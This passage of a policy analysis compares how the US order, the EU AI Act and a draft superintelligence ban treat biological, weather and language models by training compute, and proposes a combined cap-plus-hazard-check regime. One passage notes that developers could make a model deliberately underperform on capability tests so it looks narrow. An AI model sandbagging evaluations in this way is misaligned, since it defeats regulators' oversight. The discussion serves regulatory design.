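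This makes immediate designation less attractive, but it is not a reason to exclude the largest biological models permanently. The Commission could first develop the tests with a few willing providers and state in its guidelines when such a model would count as general-purpose. That would preserve some certainty for developers without affecting weather models.

### Developments in 2026

The EU changed other parts of the AI Act in July 2026 but kept the main compute threshold. The consolidated text of 27 July on the European Commission's *Article 51* page still sets the threshold for presuming systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP. The Commission must amend this threshold when necessary to reflect technical progress, so it could change the number without a revision of the whole Act.

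In late August, the web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* still had the July 2025 version, which includes the language requirement. The designation of ESM3 was still a proposal when Qureshi and colleagues wrote their paper in 2026.

Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. So even if the Commission accepted that ESM3 was general-purpose, its provider might have some time to prepare.

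The Biotech Act was still under discussion in mid-2026, according to Ruiz Serra and colleagues. They describe its AI provisions mainly as support for biotechnology, including guidance on using AI systems to develop medicines. Legislators could add a duty to assess the risks of biological models, as Qureshi and colleagues suggest. Legislators could then regulate protein models based on their biological capabilities, without deciding whether the models are general-purpose.

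## Combining lower thresholds and exemptions in one regime

The revoked US order, EU law and the draft ban can treat the same model in opposite ways. The table below applies all three to two real models and three invented ones. The real ones are DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train according to Scher and colleagues, and the largest version of ESM3. The invented ones are a small protein model, a weather model, and a language model that its developer trained on ordinary text with 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP and then on genomes with another 2 × 10^24. The table assumes that every developer is subject to all three regimes and puts its model on the market, so no research exclusion applies.

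| Model | Training compute | Revoked US order | EU law | Draft ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protein model | 5 × 10^22 FLOP | No report | Outside the rules | Needs approval |
| Largest ESM3 | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP | Report | Probably outside the rules | Prohibited unless exempt |
| Invented weather model | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | No report | Outside the rules | Prohibited unless exempt |
| DeepSeek-V3 | About 3 × 10^24 FLOP | No report | Basic duties | Prohibited |
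| Invented language and genome model | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Depends on the counting method | Strictest duties | Prohibited |

Under the US order, ESM3 is well above the biological threshold of 10^23 FLOP, while the small protein model is at half that threshold. The order would have covered the weather model and DeepSeek-V3 only if they had passed the general threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The language and genome model is harder to classify. Text accounts for about 93% of its training compute, so it is not "primarily" biological, and it is below the general threshold. But if the government had counted only the second stage of training, nearly all the data would have been biological and the compute would have been 20 times the biological threshold.

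Under EU law, a provider's duties depend mainly on whether its model can generate language. DeepSeek-V3 can, and its training used more than 10^23 FLOP, so its provider must meet the basic duties. The language and genome model also passes 10^25 FLOP, so the law presumes that it poses systemic risk. The other three models don't generate language, which suggests they fall outside these rules, although Qureshi and colleagues consider the Act itself ambiguous about ESM3.

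Under the draft ban, compute determines whether a model is covered, and purpose matters only when someone requests an exemption. ESM3 is 7% over the cap, well within the usual margin of error for compute estimates, so an honest developer might not know in advance whether such a model would exceed it.

The US order and the EU rules differ most on ESM3 and DeepSeek-V3. The order required a report on ESM3 but not on DeepSeek-V3, which used almost three times as much compute, while the EU regulates DeepSeek-V3 and probably not ESM3. The order treated biological data as a sign of hazard, whereas the EU treats language as a sign of generality. Only the draft ban affects the small protein model, even though the ban is mainly about superintelligence.

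### When the two directions are consistent

A government can consistently apply a strict rule and a lenient rule to the same protein model if the rules address different harms. For example, it might exempt the model from a compute cap meant to prevent loss of control but still require a biosecurity report because people could misuse the model. An exemption causes problems when it is granted for one reason but also removes a duty that exists for another.

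The Responsible AI Act of 2025, model legislation from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, would require independent auditors to confirm that developers of frontier systems have adequate safeguards against catastrophe. But it exempts developers who create narrow AI with limited applications and those who spend less than $1 billion on training. A company with a narrow model of dangerous viruses would therefore escape the audit. If Congress passed such an act and later added a lower threshold for biological models, it would have to rewrite the exemption too, or the new threshold would have no effect.

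A regime can also apply lower thresholds and exemptions to different requirements. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that governments could adopt several thresholds that trigger different measures depending on the degree or nature of the risk. A laboratory planning to train a protein model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP might have to report it because it exceeds a reporting threshold of 10^23, and then receive permission to exceed a cap of 10^24. The same estimate of hazard can support both decisions, because a model can be risky enough to justify a report but not a ban.

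A government may also set different thresholds for different fields in one rule. If it lowers the threshold for virus models and raises it for weather models, it expects more harm from virus models. It then needs a reason specific to weather to defend the weather exemption, because virus models are also narrow and so it can't argue that narrow models are safe.

Two rules contradict each other only when they apply to the same model, the same harm and the same requirement. Suppose one law requires biosecurity assessments for protein models above 10^23 FLOP, and another exempts narrow scientific models from them up to 10^25. ESM3 would fall under both laws, and lawmakers would have to decide which one applies, because technical evidence about ESM3 cannot settle that.

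### Medical benefit and biological hazard

Such contradictions are most likely in biology, which is the source of both the leading misuse hazard and much of the benefit people hope to get from narrow AI. The draft ban names medical technology as a ground for exemption, so a model that designs vaccines against a family of viruses would be a natural candidate. If its developer used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train it, its training compute would also be 20 times the old American threshold for biological models.

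The US government's order asked the National Academies to study how AI could increase biosecurity risks and how AI applied to biology could reduce them. It also asked for recommendations on sharing data and high-performance computing resources to help reduce those risks. The study might therefore have supported both closer oversight of biological models and more compute for them.

A truthful statement of purpose does little to resolve the conflict. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a tool that designs molecules for drug discovery. When researchers repurposed it to look for toxic molecules, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. The news story that Encode Justice cited seems to describe the same case. An inspector who had examined MegaSyn beforehand would have been right to call it medical technology, but the developers'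 purpose was a poor guide to what other people could do with the tool.

A lot of medical AI has no such overlap. A government could safely give a simple exemption to models that read scans or predict how many beds a hospital will need, as long as they really are narrow. The overlap is mostly in models of pathogens and toxins, where the benefit and the hazard often come from the same ability, so defining finer categories will not separate them.

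For these models, it seems best for the authority to decide whether to allow training based on the model's benefit, and to set conditions based on its hazard. The developer of a promising vaccine model has a good case for exceeding a compute cap, but a much weaker case for skipping a biosecurity assessment, because the assessment would usually only delay the benefit. If a model were so hazardous that no conditions on its use would be enough, the authority would have to refuse permission despite the benefit.

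The delay would matter most during an outbreak. An authority could then let training start at once and require the developer to finish the assessment before releasing the model, provided the developer kept the weights secure in the meantime. Bloomfield and colleagues would similarly relax their data rules during an outbreak.

### What labels encourage developers to do

Developers have a reason to avoid the label "biological" if it brings a lower threshold and to seek it if it brings an exemption. According to Qureshi and colleagues, Cassidy Nelson and Sophie Rose of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience warned in 2023 that developers might exploit loopholes if oversight covered too narrow a range of models. The rest of this discussion of labels is this reference's own analysis.

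A developer can sometimes avoid a label with little additional training. Suppose a law covers models trained mostly on biological sequences, and these make up 55% of a model's training data. The developer can bring the share below half by adding ordinary text equal to a little over 10% of the original dataset, which would raise training compute by about the same proportion. A developer with purely biological data would have to double its dataset. A majority test is therefore easiest to evade for developers of mixed models, which the test already handles badly.

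Seeking a domain-specific label can also take little effort. A company that wants to train a large chatbot could add medical textbooks to the training data and call it a medical assistant. It could also try to make the model look narrow by deliberately making it underperform on tests outside medicine. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that developers might do the same on tests of dangerous capabilities.

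In a combined regime, a developer could describe the same model differently to each authority. It could seek an exemption from the cap by calling the model a narrow protein model, and try to avoid the lower biosecurity threshold by calling it a broad research assistant trained on some protein data. The simplest protection is to require a single declaration of the training data and use it for both decisions.

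Given these incentives, it is fair to make a developer who seeks an exemption prove that the model is narrow, since the developer stands to gain from the exemption and holds the relevant records. EU law already places the burden of proof on providers who contest the presumption of systemic risk, and the draft ban's presumption about unauthorised runs goes further.

The same arrangement works less well for the lower threshold. If every laboratory had to prove its model harmless, many could not, because it is much harder to show that a model lacks a capability than that it has one. It would be better to make developers declare specific facts, such as whether they used a listed dataset and how much of it, because even a three-person laboratory can answer a question about its data in an afternoon. The authority would then have to show that a model is hazardous before restricting it, or that a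 declaration is false before punishing anyone.

### Mixed models and models that change

The test for mixed models should probably avoid the word "primarily". Scher and colleagues discuss an arms control agreement that takes a different approach, the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. It covers lasers designed to cause permanent blindness "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", so a weapon that also has other uses is still covered. They think the protocol's wording is too weak for superintelligence because it does not stop people from building such a system by accident. Its treatment of mixed purposes would still suit biological models.

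Applied literally, a rule of this kind would cover almost every large language model, since text from the internet contains a few genetic sequences. A regulator could avoid that by counting only the operations spent on biological data:

C_bio ≈ 6 × P × D_bio,

where P is the number of parameters and D_bio is the number of biological tokens processed in training. Suppose the language and genome model has 400 billion parameters. If a billion tokens of genetic sequences had slipped into its ordinary text, they would account for 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP. The deliberate genome training, at around 830 billion tokens, accounts for 2 × 10^24. A threshold of 10^22 FLOP for C_bio would ignore the accident and catch the deliberate training, and adding more text would not change the result.

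Mixed models often come from two developers, which raises the question of when an adapted model counts as new. If a separate laboratory did the genome training, the answer would vary greatly:

- In the EU, the laboratory would become a provider only if it used more than a third of the original compute, or about 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It used far less, so it would have no duties of its own.
- California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned model as new above 3 × 10^25 FLOP. (The original model in this example would have been too small for the bill to cover.)
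- The draft ban prohibits post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and the laboratory would exceed that limit 20 times over.

None of these limits depends on what the new data contains. Two laboratories could therefore use the same amount of compute to adapt the same model, one with weather records and the other with virus genomes, and face the same rules.

A model can also begin narrow and become broader later. The draft ban lets the international agency approve a set of small changes during training in advance, which the developer must report when it makes them. An authority could extend this beyond the training run by tying an exemption to the data and the types of output that the developer declared. If the weather laboratory later trained its model on general text so that the model could explain its forecasts, the exemption would lapse and all the earlier compute would count towards the cap. The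 laboratory could avoid this by passing its forecasts to an existing language model, which would give much the same result with no further training.

Openly released models are harder to deal with, because the authority can withdraw an exemption but can't recall a model that has been released. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that open models may warrant a lower threshold for some requirements for this reason. Releasing the weather model would still be fairly safe, but the developer of a large medical language model should perhaps have to keep the weights private to get any exemption.

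### A combined design

The following design puts these points together. It is this reference's own, and its numbers are only illustrations.

1. A general cap prohibits training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP. The count includes training that an earlier developer carried out.
2. A developer can apply to exceed the cap by proving that the model is narrow. The authority examines the training data and the types of output the model can produce, and it tests a smaller model that the developer trained in the same way within the cap.
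3. A separate hazard check applies to biology. A developer must send a short notice once C_bio exceeds 10^22 FLOP. If the training data includes listed pathogen data, the developer must also complete a biosecurity assessment, however little compute it uses.
4. If the rules disagree, the stricter one prevails. An exemption from the cap never waives the hazard check, and passing the hazard check never permits a developer to exceed the cap.

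The second step relies mostly on evidence about how the developer builds the model, because that is harder to fake than a test result. For example, a network that can only output temperatures and wind speeds on a map can't write an email.

The third step uses compute only to determine who must send a notice. Who needs an assessment depends on the pathogen data, since some of the most worrying biological tools are too small to reach any practical compute threshold. The notices would mainly help the authority check that large developers had been honest about their data.

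The regime also needs a rule for when the authority is slow to respond. A developer below the cap should be free to start training if the authority hasn't answered its notice within, say, 30 days, but a developer applying to exceed the cap should have to wait for an answer. Delaying a small project by mistake would probably do more harm than it prevented, while a mistaken exemption could allow the kind of model the cap exists to stop.

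| Model | Exceeds the cap? | Evidence of narrowness | Hazard check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protein model | No | Not needed | Notice, and assessment if it used listed data | May train |
| Largest ESM3 | Yes | Strong | Notice, and probably an assessment | May train if it passes |
| Invented weather model | Yes | Strong | None | May train |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | None | None, unless it used many sequences | Prohibited |
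| Invented language and genome model | Yes | None | Notice, and perhaps an assessment | Prohibited |

Under a combined regime, ESM3 would get both the exemption that the draft ban might give it and the oversight that the American order called for. It would probably need an assessment, because EvolutionaryScale seems to have removed pathogen data only from the open version. The company might then be allowed to train the model but not to publish its weights.

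The developer of the language and genome model could drop the text and train a new model on genomes alone with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The new model would still exceed the cap, but the developer could make a reasonable case that it was narrow. The developer would lose the ability to ask it questions in plain English, which is also the part of the project most like what the cap is meant to prevent.

The hazard check would miss a chatbot that is below the cap and was trained on very few genetic sequences but can still give a novice useful advice about pathogens. The regime would therefore also need ordinary safety tests for language models.

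A jurisdiction without a training cap could use a milder version. The EU, for example, could keep its current duties for general-purpose models, continue to leave weather models alone, and add the third step for biology. ESM3 would then face a biosecurity assessment without anyone having to decide whether it is general-purpose.

### The case for a single number

The main argument against combining lower thresholds with exemptions is that a single number is much easier to agree on and enforce. Scher and colleagues point out that international agreements often use numerical caps because these avoid disputes over the meaning of words. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for instance, limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Seismologists can estimate the size of an explosion without knowing its purpose, but there is no comparable way to measure whether a model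 is "narrow" or "safe".

A single high threshold also lets inspectors ignore most computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that inspectors could exclude data centres from further monitoring if their chips are too few, or of the wrong type, for a large training run. This approach works for a cap of 10^24 FLOP but not for a threshold of 10^22 FLOP for biological models, which 16 H100 chips can reach in about a week.

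That is a serious objection to putting the biological threshold in a treaty, but not to having the threshold at all. Each country could run the hazard check under its own law and enforce it through research funders, controls on pathogen data and the screening of DNA orders. The treaty would then contain only the cap and the exemption from it. This would leave gaps in countries with weak biosecurity laws, but so would a treaty that nobody could verify.

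A single compute threshold is also less simple than it sounds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that only four give compute thresholds, with caps ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Several also have a lower level for licensing or monitoring, or limits on the speed of a computing cluster. The MIRI draft alone has three limits on training and another on the number of chips. Counting chips has its own difficulty, because progress in distributed training may let people combine many small clusters into one large run.

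Regulators also can't sort the five models sensibly with a single threshold. Any threshold low enough to require a check of the small protein model would also apply to the weather model, which used 40 times as much compute. A country that uses only one threshold must either miss the small biological models or burden harmless science.

Exempting categories of AI also encourages lobbying. Once an agreement exempts medicine and self-driving vehicles, other industries will ask why it does not exempt them, and each new exemption will greatly benefit a few companies while adding a small risk for everyone else. The draft ban leaves room for this because its list of exemptions ends with any other activity that the Director-General deems safe. However, companies can lobby just as well for a higher compute cap, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* predicts that pressure from developers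 and politicians will affect updates to compute thresholds too.

A regime could limit the damage by applying the same test of narrowness to every industry, publishing its reasons, and making exemptions expire. The draft ban already provides for a review conference every three years. A fixed date matters. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey which found that American agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so. Publishing the reasons would be harder, because some would involve trade secrets or details about pathogens.

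Regulators' lack of expertise may be the hardest objection to answer. An authority would need specialists in how AI models generalise and specialists in pathogens, and AI and drug companies can usually pay them more. In-depth testing is also slow and expensive. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends that regulators hire and train specialists and consult experts from universities and industry, but those experts may have an interest in the outcome.

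Governments can build some of this capacity. The revoked American order required the Secretary of Energy to develop tools for evaluating whether AI models could produce biological, chemical, nuclear or other threats. The design above also requires few of the most difficult judgments, because scientific projects above 10^24 FLOP would be rare and only developers with listed pathogen data would need an assessment. Even so, a country without staff qualified to judge exemptions would be better off with a plain cap.

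Scher and colleagues already envisage introducing their restrictions in stages. Exemptions could also be phased in, since granting one later is much easier than withdrawing one from a laboratory that has built a project around it. Negotiators could start with the cap, give inspectors a year or two of practice on runs below it, and then exempt the clearest cases, such as weather models.
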